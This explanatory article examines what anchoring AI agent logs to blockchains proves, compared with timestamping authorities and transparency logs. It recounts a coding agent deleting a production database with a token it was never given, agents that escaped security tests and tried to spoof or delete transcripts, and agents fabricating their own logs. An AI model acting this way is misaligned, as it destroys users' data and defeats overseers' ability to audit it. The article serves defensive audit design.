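# Limits of anchoring AI logs to public ledgers

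## What an anchored AI log is and what it is asked to prove

Anchoring an AI log means publishing a digest of it, a short cryptographic fingerprint, on a public ledger. A public ledger is a blockchain, such as Bitcoin or Ethereum, that anyone can read and write to and that no single party runs. The log stays private. If someone alters it later, its digest no longer matches the published one, so a verifier (an auditor, a court, the other side in a dispute) can detect the change. The method appeals to people who worry about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by operating other software, because an agent can do a lot of damage with nobody watching and its log may be the only trace. An older method gives similar protection by having a trusted service, called a timestamping authority (TSA), sign the digest together with the current time, so anyone deciding whether to anchor a log has to ask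 what the ledger adds.

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds and a single request to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, recounts that the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch and used an access token from an unrelated file. Crane blamed both Railway and Cursor, the coding tool, and contacted lawyers. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the request had a valid token, that Railway's system processed it as it would a request from any script, and that Railway had since recovered the data.

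Both companies gave their side in public, and neither accused the other of doctoring a log. Suppose instead that only one side has a record of what happened. A vendor runs an agent that maintains a customer's database, and the database is deleted one afternoon. The vendor produces a log from its own server, which records the customer's engineer approving the deletion at 14:02 and the agent carrying it out at 14:03. The engineer denies approving anything. The vendor is the operator, meaning the organisation that runs the AI system and usually holds its logs. It will probably have to pay for the loss if the 14:02 entry is false.

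### The cryptography involved

A hash function turns a file of any length into a fixed-length digest. SHA-256, the most common choice in proposals for agent logs, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing a single comma gives an unrelated digest. Nobody has published a way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 digest.

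A signer creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone who controlled the private key signed exactly those bytes. The verifier needs other evidence to link the key to a person or firm.

In a hash chain, each record contains the digest of the record before it. If someone edits record 40, the digest stored in record 41 is wrong; if they correct 41, the digest in 42 is wrong, and so on to the end. This stops someone who can reach only one record, but not the operator, who holds the whole file and can recompute every later digest. Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, describes an open-source logging package for agents in which an operator can delete an embarrassing day and rebuild the chain, leaving the file consistent. The paper also describes the usual remedy, a witness outside the operator's control who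 periodically stores the number of records and the latest digest.

A Merkle tree lets one digest stand for a whole batch. Take four records with digests *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and write H for the hash function. Hash the digests in pairs, then hash the results together:

root = H( H(*a*, *b*), H(*c*, *d*) )

To show that the third record belongs to this Merkle root, the operator gives the verifier the record, *d* and H(*a*, *b*), and the verifier recomputes the root. The two digests form an inclusion proof, which does not disclose the contents of the other records. The proof grows slowly with the number of records. For one record among a million, it takes 20 digests, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

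A public ledger applies the chaining idea to a shared database. It groups users' transactions into blocks, each block contains the digest of the previous one, and many independently run computers keep copies. To change an old entry, an attacker would have to rebuild every later block and get the rest of the network to accept the replacement. A digest is small enough to fit inside a transaction.

### One record, from capture to check

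*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) divides the process into six steps: capture, canonicalize, hash, anchor, certify, and verify. The paper is a position piece by an independent researcher and reports no test of a working system, but the steps are a fair description of how anchoring schemes work, and we can follow the disputed 14:02 entry through them.

Capture is the job of the recorder, the software or hardware that turns an AI system's actions into log records. It might write:

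`{"action":"approve_delete","actor":"customer-engineer","seq":41,"target":"volume-7","time":"2026-11-03T14:02:10Z"}`

The recorder has to do this when the event happens. PocketOS's agent also produced what Crane calls a confession, a list of the safety rules it had broken, but the model generated that text afterwards in answer to a question, so it can't replace a record of the event.

The next step is to convert the entry to a standard form. Another program might store the same entry with the fields in a different order or a space after each colon. The content would be the same, but the digest would change, and a genuine record would look like a forgery. For JSON, the text format in the example, a published scheme fixes the order and spacing. Screenshots and transcripts need their own rules.

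Then the software hashes the result, which protects only the bytes included in the hash. Stone (2026), in *AIVS*, proposes an archive format for agent sessions in which each record's hash covers seven fields: row number, session, action type, tool name, cost, time and previous hash. It leaves out the action's inputs and outputs so that software can shorten or redact them without breaking the chain. If the vendor had used this format, it could replace "volume-7" with another volume a month later and the chain would still verify. It could also change the record of any JavaScript the agent ran, because the code and its own hash are both stored in the unprotected inputs, although Stone describes the stored code as cryptographic proof of what ran. An operator using the format would do better to anchor a digest of the complete archive file, which covers everything in it.

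Brömme suggests sending high-impact events, such as approvals and external tool calls, to the ledger at once and collecting routine messages in a Merkle tree so that only the root is sent. The anchoring time is when a verifier can confirm that the ledger includes the digest and, on ledgers with a finality rule, that the entry is final. For the 14:02 entry, that might be 14:20, or after midnight if it goes in the daily batch. Until then, during the compromise window, the vendor can still change the record unnoticed. The order of anchors is also weak evidence of the order of events, since fees, batching and network delays affect which transaction is recorded first.

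The operator then keeps a certificate that links the digest to its place on the ledger, along with any inclusion proof. Months later, the verifier asks for the record, converts it to the standard form, hashes it, follows the proof to the root and looks for that root on the ledger. This works only if somebody has kept the record. If the vendor has lost it, the verifier has nothing to compare with the 64-character hash on the ledger.

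### Six claims a verifier may want to make

The customer's lawyer would like the log to settle the whole dispute. That would take six separate claims:

1. The record existed by time T. If T is earlier than the customer's complaint, the vendor did not invent the 14:02 entry in response to it.
2. The record has not changed since T.
3. There is only one version of the log. An operator who keeps two and shows one to the customer and the other to an insurer is guilty of equivocation.
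4. Nothing is missing. This is completeness: every event that should be in the log is in it, including, say, a warning that the agent ignored at 14:01.
5. The record came from the stated source, here the customer's engineer.
6. What the record says is true, and the engineer did approve the deletion.

A digest by itself supports the claims about time T, which are existence and integrity. The verifier finds digest *x* on the ledger with time T, and the vendor hands over a record *r* for which H(*r*) = *x*. Since nobody can produce a different record with that digest, *x* must have been computed from *r*, so *r* existed by time T and has not changed since. This doesn't show how long before T the record was created, and it doesn't rule out changes made between the event and T.

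That calculation doesn't verify the other claims. A vendor with two versions of its log can anchor both, and both will pass. A log that omits the 14:01 warning still has a valid digest. Stone lists completeness among the things AIVS proves, but in the narrower sense that nobody has inserted or deleted rows since the archive's creation. Stone then warns that an agent in charge of its own logging can fabricate a consistent chain from the start.

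The ledger identifies at most the account that submitted the digest, not the source of the text, because anyone can hash text that someone else wrote. A signature from the engineer's own key would help the vendor show the source, provided the key was the engineer's. An AIVS archive includes a public key but no assurance of whose it is.

Anchoring a log does not show that its entries are true. By Abdelwahab's account, the request that deleted PocketOS's database also made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. The company later recovered the data. A recorder that copied the screen would have logged the backups as gone, and anchoring that log would have preserved the mistake. A ledger cannot check whether the data it receives about the outside world is true, which people who work on blockchains call the oracle problem.

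Brömme makes nearly the same distinction, arguing that hash anchoring proves integrity and existence in time, while authorship, authorisation, correctness and authentic capture need other controls. For example, a compromised logging system could suppress the real message and anchor a harmless substitute. Brömme also calls for a formal model that separates integrity, existence in time, provenance, completeness of capture, authorisation and validity of content. That list should also include equivocation as a separate item, because two conflicting logs can each be intact and correctly dated.

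Like the operator, the agents being logged can have a reason to falsify the record. Brömme starts from the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that had escaped OpenAI's internal security tests. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. They also documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete the transcripts. Anchoring would have made it harder to rewrite messages recorded and anchored before the tampering, but it would not have helped with messages that were never recorded.

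### Who proposes such logs

Three Internet-Drafts from 2026 propose designs for agent logs. One is Stone's archive format. Another, Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* (2026), specifies a record format in which each hash covers the complete previous record. Sharif also wants high-risk systems to log the authorisation before any action that changes something outside the agent, since a log entry written afterwards cannot show that a check came first. In Emirdag's *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (2026), the operator signs each record and submits it to an independent custodian. The custodian runs a transparency log, which is an append-only log that has a named operator and that outsiders can check for consistency. The custodian must guarantee that two readers never see different versions.

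The drafts differ over whom to distrust. At higher trust levels, Sharif recommends that a component separate from the agent, such as a gateway, write the records, reasoning that this component has no incentive to alter them. That reasoning is doubtful when the vendor owns the gateway, because the customer in the 14:02 dispute suspects the vendor at least as much as the agent. Emirdag's custodian is independent of the operator, but the operator still captures and submits the records.

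None of the three depends on a blockchain. Sharif lists one as a possible place to keep a session's closing digest, alongside a timestamping authority (TSA), and makes a TSA's token an optional field. Stone wants archives that people can verify without contacting any server or blockchain, and advises adding a timestamp under RFC 3161, the usual standard for TSAs, where the time matters. Even Brömme, who assumes a blockchain, writes that trusted timestamps or transparency logs could support the same evidence model as long as the designer states what people must trust when using each one.

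An Internet-Draft is a working document, not a standard, that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It expires after six months unless the author replaces it, and according to its boilerplate, it should be cited only as work in progress. All three drafts have their author's surname in the file name, which marks them as individual submissions. The names of drafts adopted by an IETF working group begin with "draft-ietf". The "Standards Track" label at the top of Sharif's draft reflects the author's intention, not a decision by the IETF. The April version of Emirdag's draft expired on 15 October 2026.

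### What the EU AI Act requires

All three drafts present the EU's AI Act as a reason to keep such logs, but Article 12 of the Act requires much less than they offer. High-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime, according to the text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The logs must capture events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and monitor its operation by the organisations that use it. For remote biometric identification, the logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

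Article 12 does not mention digests, signatures, hash chains or outside timestamps, so on its wording an ordinary log file that the operator can edit could qualify. Sharif's draft says the article also requires logging to conform to recognised standards, but the current text has no such sentence. Harmonised standards may yet specify protections against editing, and the Act presumes that systems built to those standards comply. Only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

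The Article 12 duty does not apply yet. An amending regulation, signed on 8 July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. Sharif's draft, dated August 2026, still gives that month as the start. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that maintains a rental company's database probably falls into neither high-risk class, so its vendor would be keeping the log by choice.

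Some researchers doubt that the usual logs record the right things. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that logging inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors is not enough where people and AI share the work, because many failures come from unclear delegation or poor oversight. The dispute over who approved the deletion is a failure of that kind, and anchoring a log cannot add information that the recorder never wrote.

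### The test of added assurance

Each claimed benefit of ledger anchoring has to be tested by whether it lets a verifier reject a false account that they could not reject with an ordinary trusted timestamp. If the vendor had obtained an ordinary timestamp on its log that afternoon, the customer could already reject a version rewritten after the complaint, because the TSA's signed token would match only the original bytes. A ledger anchor from the same afternoon would give the same result. Neither method would expose an approval that the vendor invented at 14:10 if it submitted the digest at 14:20. A ledger is more likely to help if the TSA signed a token with last month's date as a favour to the vendor, because then the timestamp itself is false.

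## How to timestamp a log, by an authority and on a ledger

People have worried that a timestamping service might sign a false date since digital timestamping began. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) starts from a service that keeps a dated copy of every document its clients send. Such a service can read the documents, has to store them all, and may lose or corrupt them. Two changes deal with those problems. The client sends a digest instead of the document, and the service adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it, so it has nothing to store. But neither change prevents the service from signing any date a client asks for.

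### Linked timestamps and the newspaper

Haber and Stornetta's first remedy was to tie each timestamp to its neighbours. The service numbers the requests it receives, and its signed certificate for request *n* is

C(*n*) = ( *n*, time, client, digest, L(*n*) )

where L(*n*), the linking information, consists of the time, client and digest from request *n* − 1 and a hash of L(*n* − 1). Once the next request comes in, the service also sends the client the identity of whoever made it.

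The customer may suspect that the vendor and the service have forged a certificate with last month's date. If so, the customer can ask the next client in the sequence for its certificate, which should contain the vendor's digest, and then ask the client after that. The forgers would need a fake chain longer than the customer is willing to check.

This works only if some of those clients have kept their certificates. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) proposed combining the digests in a Merkle tree and printing each day's root in a newspaper advertisement. Libraries in many places keep newspapers on microfilm, so changing every copy would be very hard. According to *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020), the company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995,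 and photographs from 2018 show Haber with Surety's then-current hash circled in the New York Times.

A newspaper notice provides most of what a ledger anchor does: a dated public copy of the digest that the timestamping service cannot withdraw. The ledger is faster, and software can check it without anyone having to find an old newspaper.

### A timestamp from an authority

Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, did without the links and the newspaper. Their document is RFC 3161, and people who rely on it trust the TSA's clock and signature. For the vendor in the 14:02 dispute, the procedure would run as follows:

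1. The vendor's software hashes the log and sends the TSA the digest, the name of the hash function and, preferably, a nonce, which is a large random number that it uses only once. The log stays with the vendor.
2. The TSA checks that the digest has the right length for that hash function. The standard forbids it to examine the digest in any other way.
3. The TSA makes a token containing the digest, the time in UTC, a serial number, the nonce, and an identifier for the policy it follows. It signs the token with a key that it uses for nothing else.
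4. The vendor's software confirms that the signature is valid and that the digest, hash function and nonce match the request. If anything is wrong, it rejects the token. It should also check that the TSA's certificate, which links the signing key to the TSA, is still in force.
5. Months later, a verifier hashes the log, compares the result with the digest in the token, and checks the signature.

Without the nonce, an attacker on the network could answer the request with an old token for the same digest. The token must not identify the requester, so it is not evidence of who made the log.

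The time in a token can include fractions of a second, and an optional field gives its accuracy, down to microseconds. If a token has a time of 14:20:05 and an accuracy of one second, the TSA created it between 14:20:04 and 14:20:06. A verifier can put the vendor's separate tokens for two events in order only when their times differ by more than the sum of their accuracies, unless the TSA has set a flag that guarantees the order of its tokens. The TSA supplies all these figures itself, and a verifier cannot check them from the token alone.

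### A thousand records under one root

The vendor can cover many records with one timestamp. Haber and Stornetta suggested that a company hash each day's documents into a log and timestamp only the log, and a Merkle tree does the same with shorter proofs. Suppose the vendor closes a batch of 1,000 records that includes the 14:02 entry. Hashing their digests in pairs reduces them to a single root in ten rounds, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. (If a round has an odd number of digests, the software can duplicate the last one.) The inclusion proof for any record is therefore ten 32-byte digests, or 320 bytes, plus a note of whether each belongs on the left or the right.

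The 14:02 entry has sequence number 41. If the log counts from 0, record 40 is its partner in the first round. The vendor gives the verifier the entry and ten digests, *p*1 to *p*10. The verifier hashes the entry to get *h*0 and continues:

| Round | The verifier computes | Records that the supplied digest covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *h*1 = H(*p*1, *h*0) | 40 |
| 2 | *h*2 = H(*h*1, *p*2) | 42–43 |
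| 3 | *h*3 = H(*h*2, *p*3) | 44–47 |
| 4 | *h*4 = H(*p*4, *h*3) | 32–39 |
| 5 | *h*5 = H(*h*4, *p*5) | 48–63 |
| 6 | *h*6 = H(*p*6, *h*5) | 0–31 |
| 7 | *h*7 = H(*h*6, *p*7) | 64–127 |
| 8 | *h*8 = H(*h*7, *p*8) | 128–255 |
| 9 | *h*9 = H(*h*8, *p*9) | 256–511 |
| 10 | *h*10 = H(*h*9, *p*10) | 512–999 |

If *h*10 equals the root in the TSA's token or on the ledger, the entry was in the batch. If the vendor has changed the approver's name since then, *h*0 and every value after it will be different. The vendor can't make *h*10 match the root by supplying different digests, because that would require finding two inputs with the same hash.

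### Bitcoin by way of OpenTimestamps

OpenTimestamps is free software, supported by public servers, for anchoring digests to Bitcoin. When the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd announced it, he explained that a separate transaction for every file would be inefficient and expensive, so the system batches digests from all its users. Each second, an aggregation server builds a Merkle tree from the new digests and passes the root to a calendar server. The calendar server periodically combines many of these roots into another tree and puts that tree's root in one Bitcoin transaction. Bitcoin's software then builds a Merkle tree from all the transactions in a block and writes its root into the block's 80-byte header, so a series of hashes connects the vendor's log to the header.

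There is no practical limit to how many files one transaction can timestamp. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* describes how Todd used OpenTimestamps to timestamp all 750 million of the Internet Archive's files.

An OpenTimestamps proof is a list of operations, such as appending bytes, prepending bytes, and hashing. The verifier repeats them in order, starting with the digest of the log, and compares the result with the block header in their own copy of the Bitcoin ledger. An aggregation server could go offline, but it could not forge a proof, because the forged proof's result would not match any header.

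The vendor gets an incomplete proof file in about a second. The file only identifies a calendar server whose operator has promised to put the digest on Bitcoin and keep the rest of the proof. The Bitcoin transaction takes a few hours to confirm. Until the vendor runs the program's upgrade command and saves the full proof, it depends on that server staying available. By default, the program uses two calendar servers in case one disappears.

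### Ethereum by way of a smart contract

On Ethereum, an operator can store roots in a smart contract, a program on the ledger that people run by sending it transactions. The contract in *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) is about 30 lines of code. At the end of each batch, the operator's account sends the contract the new root and a reference to the previous one. The contract stores both under the batch number, along with the account's address and the time of the block. A verifier looks up the batch number and compares the stored root with the one they calculated.

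The verifier has to know which contract and which account are the vendor's. Otherwise the vendor could set up several accounts and later point to whichever one suits it. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that the operator publish both addresses separately, for example in a signed document.

### What the time on a ledger means

An anchor, like a TSA's token, gives only an upper bound on when the record was made. How tight the bound is depends on the block's timestamp, which Bitcoin's rules constrain only loosely.

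The miner who assembles a Bitcoin block writes the time into its header. Other computers on the network accept the block if this time is later than the median time of the previous eleven blocks and less than two hours ahead of the network's current time. *(Short Paper) Towards More Reliable Bitcoin Timestamps* (Szalachowski, 2018) points out that block times need not be in order and can be wrong by hours. Bitcoin Wiki's *Block timestamp* says they are accurate to within an hour or two. Todd puts the margin at two or three hours, even if a sizable minority of miners are cheating, and is almost certain that the day will be right.

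If the block's time is too late, the verifier dates the vendor's log later than necessary, which is a small loss for an honest vendor. If it is too early, a log that the vendor made after the deletion can appear to come from before it. *How accurate are the Bitcoin timestamps?*, a post on the Bitcoin developers' mailing list, observes that the two-hour rule limits how late a block's time can be, but the rules set no tight limit on how early it can be.

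Blocks appear about every ten minutes, so the median of the last eleven is usually about an hour old, and any miner can backdate a block by nearly that much. Backdating it further takes a lot of computing power. Lopp, in *Bitcoin Timestamp Security*, calculates that a miner would have to produce six of eleven consecutive blocks to have a real effect on the median. A miner with 1 per cent of the network's power would do this about once in 43,000 years, and Lopp's formula gives about once in 25 days for a miner with 10 per cent. To shift the median as far as possible, a miner needs six blocks in a row, and even then the median is normally only about two hours old, or six hours if the blocks come an hour apart. Hardly any vendor could arrange this to win a dispute over one database. But a Bitcoin anchor, unlike a TSA's token, still can't show whether a record existed at 14:05 or only at 15:00.

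Ethereum is stricter, because its protocol assigns each block to a fixed 12-second slot. Szalachowski proposes a way to narrow the range for Bitcoin. The verifier asks a TSA to timestamp the latest block's header, puts a digest of the resulting token in the next block, and asks the TSA to timestamp that block's header too. The new block must have appeared between the times on the two tokens, which are typically about ten minutes apart. This method relies on the sort of authority that people use Bitcoin to avoid. An operator could also get a TSA's token for the log straight away and anchor a digest of the token. The token would supply the precise time, and the anchor would show that the TSA hadn't made the token weeks later.

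### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues' smart contract is one part of a larger system for logging AI agents. For each action, their recorder stores what the model proposed to do, which automatic checks the proposal went through, who approved it, what command ran and what changed as a result. Other fields record the documents and environment the agent was using, its code versions, and any other agent that gave it the task. The recorder leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it. The paper recommends putting a human approver's signature in the approval field, which in the 14:02 dispute would be much stronger evidence than the engineer's job title in plain text.

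The software encrypts the full content of each action and stores it separately. A short event record contains a hash of that content, and the event records form a hash chain. At the end of batch *t*, the recorder builds a Merkle tree with root M(*t*) and combines it with the previous anchor:

R(*t*) = H( M(*t*), R(*t* − 1) )

Only R(*t*) and the reference to the previous anchor go on the ledger. If the operator removes an entire batch, the next R no longer matches the remaining log. A verifier also needs the previous R, which is one more digest than in the example with 1,000 records.

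The tests used a Python prototype and mostly synthetic workloads, in which a generator imitated an agent making up to 10,000 tool calls of eight kinds. With all the protections on, the median time to record an event was about 48 microseconds. Ordinary JSON logging took 20 microseconds on the same machine, so the protections added about 27, although the paper describes the full 48 as added latency. Storage per event rose from 272 to 512 bytes. One event in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds because it completed a batch and the software had to sign a transaction. A real system could do the signing in the background. Overheads were smaller on 38 events from real runs of a coding agent.

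*AuditWeave* (2026), which describes another logging library, reports about 44,600 hash-chained events a second on one processor core, or 22 microseconds per event. A call to a model or database typically takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds, so speed is no reason to leave out a hash chain.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, adding one layer of protection at a time. The rates at which the software detected the changes were:

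| Protection | Edits | Deletions | Reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured records only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain added | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Merkle tree added | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ledger anchor added | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The hash chain missed a change to the last record because no later record contained its digest. The Merkle tree detected that change, leaving nothing more for the ledger to detect, but the ledger did help in a separate test with two conflicting logs.

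Tampering was easier to detect in these tests than it would be in the 14:02 dispute. The simulated attacker altered a record but left the hashes around it alone, whereas the vendor could rebuild them all to match. Only a root that somebody outside the company already had, such as one in a TSA's token, would then expose the change. The authors didn't test the system with a TSA, so their results don't measure what the ledger adds when a TSA is already in use.

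### The cost of a short compromise window

Ethereum charges for a transaction according to the work it involves, in units of gas. The cost of an anchor is the gas it uses, multiplied by the price of gas and the price of ether, Ethereum's currency. Over 100 transactions on a test version of Base, a secondary chain built on top of Ethereum, an anchor used 91,800 gas on average. The dollar figures are projections from that measurement. Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed a gas price of 30 gwei on Ethereum itself (a gwei is a billionth of an ether) and 0.01 gwei on a secondary chain, with ether at $2,500. For 100,000 events, at one event a second, the results are:

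| Events per batch | Compromise window | Ethereum | Secondary chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Both prices fluctuate, and the cost changes in proportion. At a gas price of 1 gwei, for example, the thousand anchors in the middle row would cost about $230 on Ethereum. A budget for anchoring should therefore use current prices.

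The windows in the table are too short because they cover only the time it takes to fill a batch. The vendor can also change records while the transaction waits for a place on the ledger. And if an agent goes idle with 60 records in a batch of 100, those records stay unanchored until it produces 40 more, which might be the next morning. A recorder should close a batch after a set time even if it isn't full.

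How short the window needs to be depends on when the operator learns which records matter. Haber and Stornetta argued that a company which routinely timestamps everything is hard to suspect, because by the time it learns which documents are incriminating, it is too late to alter them. This is a good argument for daily batches of ordinary business records, but a much weaker one when an agent deletes a database, because the vendor may know within minutes that the 14:02 entry will determine who pays. For such actions the vendor would have to send out each digest at once, as Brömme suggests, and a TSA can return a token without waiting for a block.

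### Mistakes that spoil the evidence

Exporting an honest log from a database can change its digest even when the order and spacing of the fields stay the same. One JSON program writes 2.0 where another writes 2, or stores "é" as a single character where another stores an "e" followed by an accent. The Flight Recorder uses a binary format, deterministic CBOR, with fixed rules for the order of fields and the encoding of numbers. A simpler precaution is to keep the exact bytes that the software hashed and give the verifier those instead of an export from the database.

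A company that deletes its logs after 90 days will be left with anchors but no records to check against them. It also needs to keep the proofs, which are easier to overlook. Even if the vendor has the 14:02 entry and the root is on the ledger, the verifier can't connect them without the ten digests in between. Keeping the digests of all 1,000 records takes only 32 kilobytes and lets the vendor rebuild the proof for any of them. OpenTimestamps users can lose part of a proof by never running the upgrade command. TSA users need to keep their tokens too, since the standard doesn't require a TSA to store copies.

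A third mistake is to publish the digest of something that people can guess. If the vendor anchors each approval separately, someone who knows the format and the names of the customer's 20 engineers can hash every combination of engineer, second of the day, and "approve" or "refuse". A laptop can try all of these, about 3.5 million, in seconds. The match shows which engineer approved or refused, and when.

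Publishing only a Merkle root makes guessing much harder, but the inclusion proofs bring back some of the risk. In the example with 1,000 records, *p*1 is the digest of record 40, so anyone who receives the proof for the 14:02 entry can test guesses about record 40. The recorder can prevent this by adding a secret salt, a long random value, to each record before hashing it. The Flight Recorder encrypts the content of each action, but its event records contain a hash of the unencrypted text, and the paper describes no salt. An auditor who has an event record but not the key could therefore confirm a guess about a short, predictable action.

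### Personal data on a permanent ledger

Approvals that name people are personal data, so the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to them. In July the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national regulators, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The EDPB says an unsalted hash is generally not enough to protect personal data on a public blockchain. A hash with a salt or a secret key is better, but the EDPB still counts it as personal data. If an organisation has to put something on the ledger, the EDPB prefers a form that serves only as proof of existence, such as a keyed hash, with the data itself stored elsewhere. Later in the guidelines, it advises against recording personal data on a blockchain even in hashed form. The two passages are hard to reconcile unless the keyed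 hash is a fallback for organisations that need a ledger.

People can ask an organisation to erase their data, but nobody can practically delete an entry from Bitcoin. The EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse. It expects organisations to plan ahead so that they can erase the data and the salt from their own systems, leaving a hash that no one can link to a person. If the vendor destroys record 40 and its salt but keeps the digest, the proofs for other entries in the batch, such as the 14:02 entry, still work. Erasure takes more care in the Flight Recorder, because the software derives each event's encryption key from a key for the whole batch. Deleting an event's key therefore achieves nothing while the batch key exists.

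The account that sends the anchors can also expose personal data. In a report on its public consultation, the EDPB (2026) rejected proposals that wallet addresses should never count as personal data, even if they can identify someone. A developer who anchors the company's logs from a personal wallet creates a permanent public record of their own activity, so the company should use an account that isn't tied to an individual.

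The EDPB guidelines discuss hashes of personal data, but how they apply to a single root over a thousand salted records is less clear. Where they apply, the EDPB wants organisations to use a public blockchain only if public access is necessary for at least one purpose of the processing. A TSA does not have to publish the digest it receives, so an operator that could use one would have to explain why its log needs a public ledger. The most plausible explanation is that the other side in a dispute would not trust any TSA the operator chose.

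## Choosing between a timestamping authority, a transparency log and a blockchain

The customer in the 14:02 dispute has reason to reject a timestamp from a TSA that the vendor picked, because the vendor may have paid for a false date. An altered log has a new digest, so the vendor can pass it off as the original only by getting an old date onto the new digest. A comparison of the methods should therefore identify who would have to cheat, or lose control of a key, before a digest made today could carry last month's date. In the table below, a witness is an outside organisation that checks a transparency log and signs its current root.

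| Method | What has to go wrong | What the verifier needs besides the record and its inclusion proof | How long the evidence lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One TSA | The TSA cheats, or someone steals its key | The token and the TSA's certificate | As long as someone keeps the token and the signature stays secure |
| Three TSAs, all required | All three cheat or lose their keys | Three tokens and three certificates | As long as someone keeps all three tokens and the signatures stay secure |
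| Transparency log with witnesses | The log's operator cheats and enough witnesses join in | A root signed by the log and the witnesses, and their public keys | As long as someone keeps the signed root and the signatures stay secure |
| Public ledger | Someone overpowers the rest of the network for long enough to rewrite its history | A copy of the ledger, or a website that reads it | As long as people keep running the ledger |

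Cost rarely decides the choice. By Bindschaedler and colleagues' figures, a thousand anchors on a secondary chain cost $2.30, although they rate ledger anchors as moderately expensive and TSAs and transparency logs as cheap. Using three TSAs means sending three small requests instead of one.

### A trusted party that signed false dates

WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, issued certificates that browsers use to check that a website is genuine. People relied on the dates it signed much as they would rely on a TSA's, although it was not acting as one. From 1 January 2016, industry rules barred certificate authorities from using the ageing hash function SHA-1 in new certificates. Browsers enforced the rule by checking each certificate's start date, which the authority itself had written. WoSign kept issuing SHA-1 certificates in January 2016 and backdated them to December 2015.

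Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*, a public record of the investigation, puts the number of backdated certificates at about 67. WoSign at first denied the allegations and then, according to the PKI Consortium (2016), admitted to backdating 64 after Mozilla had found forensic evidence. But WoSign described 47 of the 64 as normal orders and said most of the others either resulted from a software fault or really were issued on 31 December. Google (2016) reported that the investigation found WoSign had knowingly and intentionally issued improper certificates.

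Most of the evidence was circumstantial. Sixty-two of the certificates had a start date of Sunday 20 December, although WoSign's staff rarely issued this type of certificate outside working days. Investigators could prove backdating cryptographically for only six, three of which WoSign had signed after the deadline. Each of the six contained a signed timestamp from an outside transparency log that was later than the certificate's own date. One certificate dated 20 December included a log timestamp from 18 January. WoSign couldn't have included that timestamp before it existed, so it must have signed the certificate on 18 January or later.

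Alkemade (2016), a security researcher who analysed the certificates, told Mozilla's mailing list that there was no hard cryptographic evidence that the others had not existed in December, and feared that nothing could provide it. A customer given a falsely dated TSA token would be in the same position, because the signature shows that the TSA signed the token, but not when. WoSign's certificates happened to contain the proof against it, and a vendor who buys a false token is unlikely to be careless enough to leave such proof.

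Audits didn't help much. WoSign had passed them, and told Mozilla that two of its other faults were too technical for most auditors to find. Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) announced that Mozilla would no longer accept audits from Ernst & Young Hong Kong, and that Firefox would reject WoSign certificates with a start date after 21 October 2016. WoSign could have evaded the cutoff by backdating certificates again, so Mozilla threatened to remove it immediately and permanently if anyone caught it doing so.

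That threat is also the best argument for relying on a single TSA. A TSA with thousands of customers would risk its whole business to help one vendor out of a dispute over one database. The argument is weaker for a small TSA, or one that gets most of its income from the vendor.

### Three authorities instead of one

The vendor can send the same digest to several TSAs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has a 1 per cent chance of colluding with the vendor or of losing its key to an attacker. If three TSAs fail independently and the verifier insists on all three tokens, the chance that all three are false is

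0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. But then an honest vendor who mislays one token has no valid evidence. If the verifier accepts any two of the three, the chance that at least two are false is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,400, which is still more than thirty times better than a single TSA.

These figures depend heavily on the TSAs failing independently. If a tenth of each TSA's 1 per cent risk comes from something that would hit all three at once, all three fail together about one time in 1,000. That is a thousand times as often as if their failures were independent, and adding a fourth or fifth TSA with the same weakness would hardly change it. TSAs that run the same signing software share its flaws, and a government can order every TSA in its territory to sign something or to keep quiet about a stolen key.

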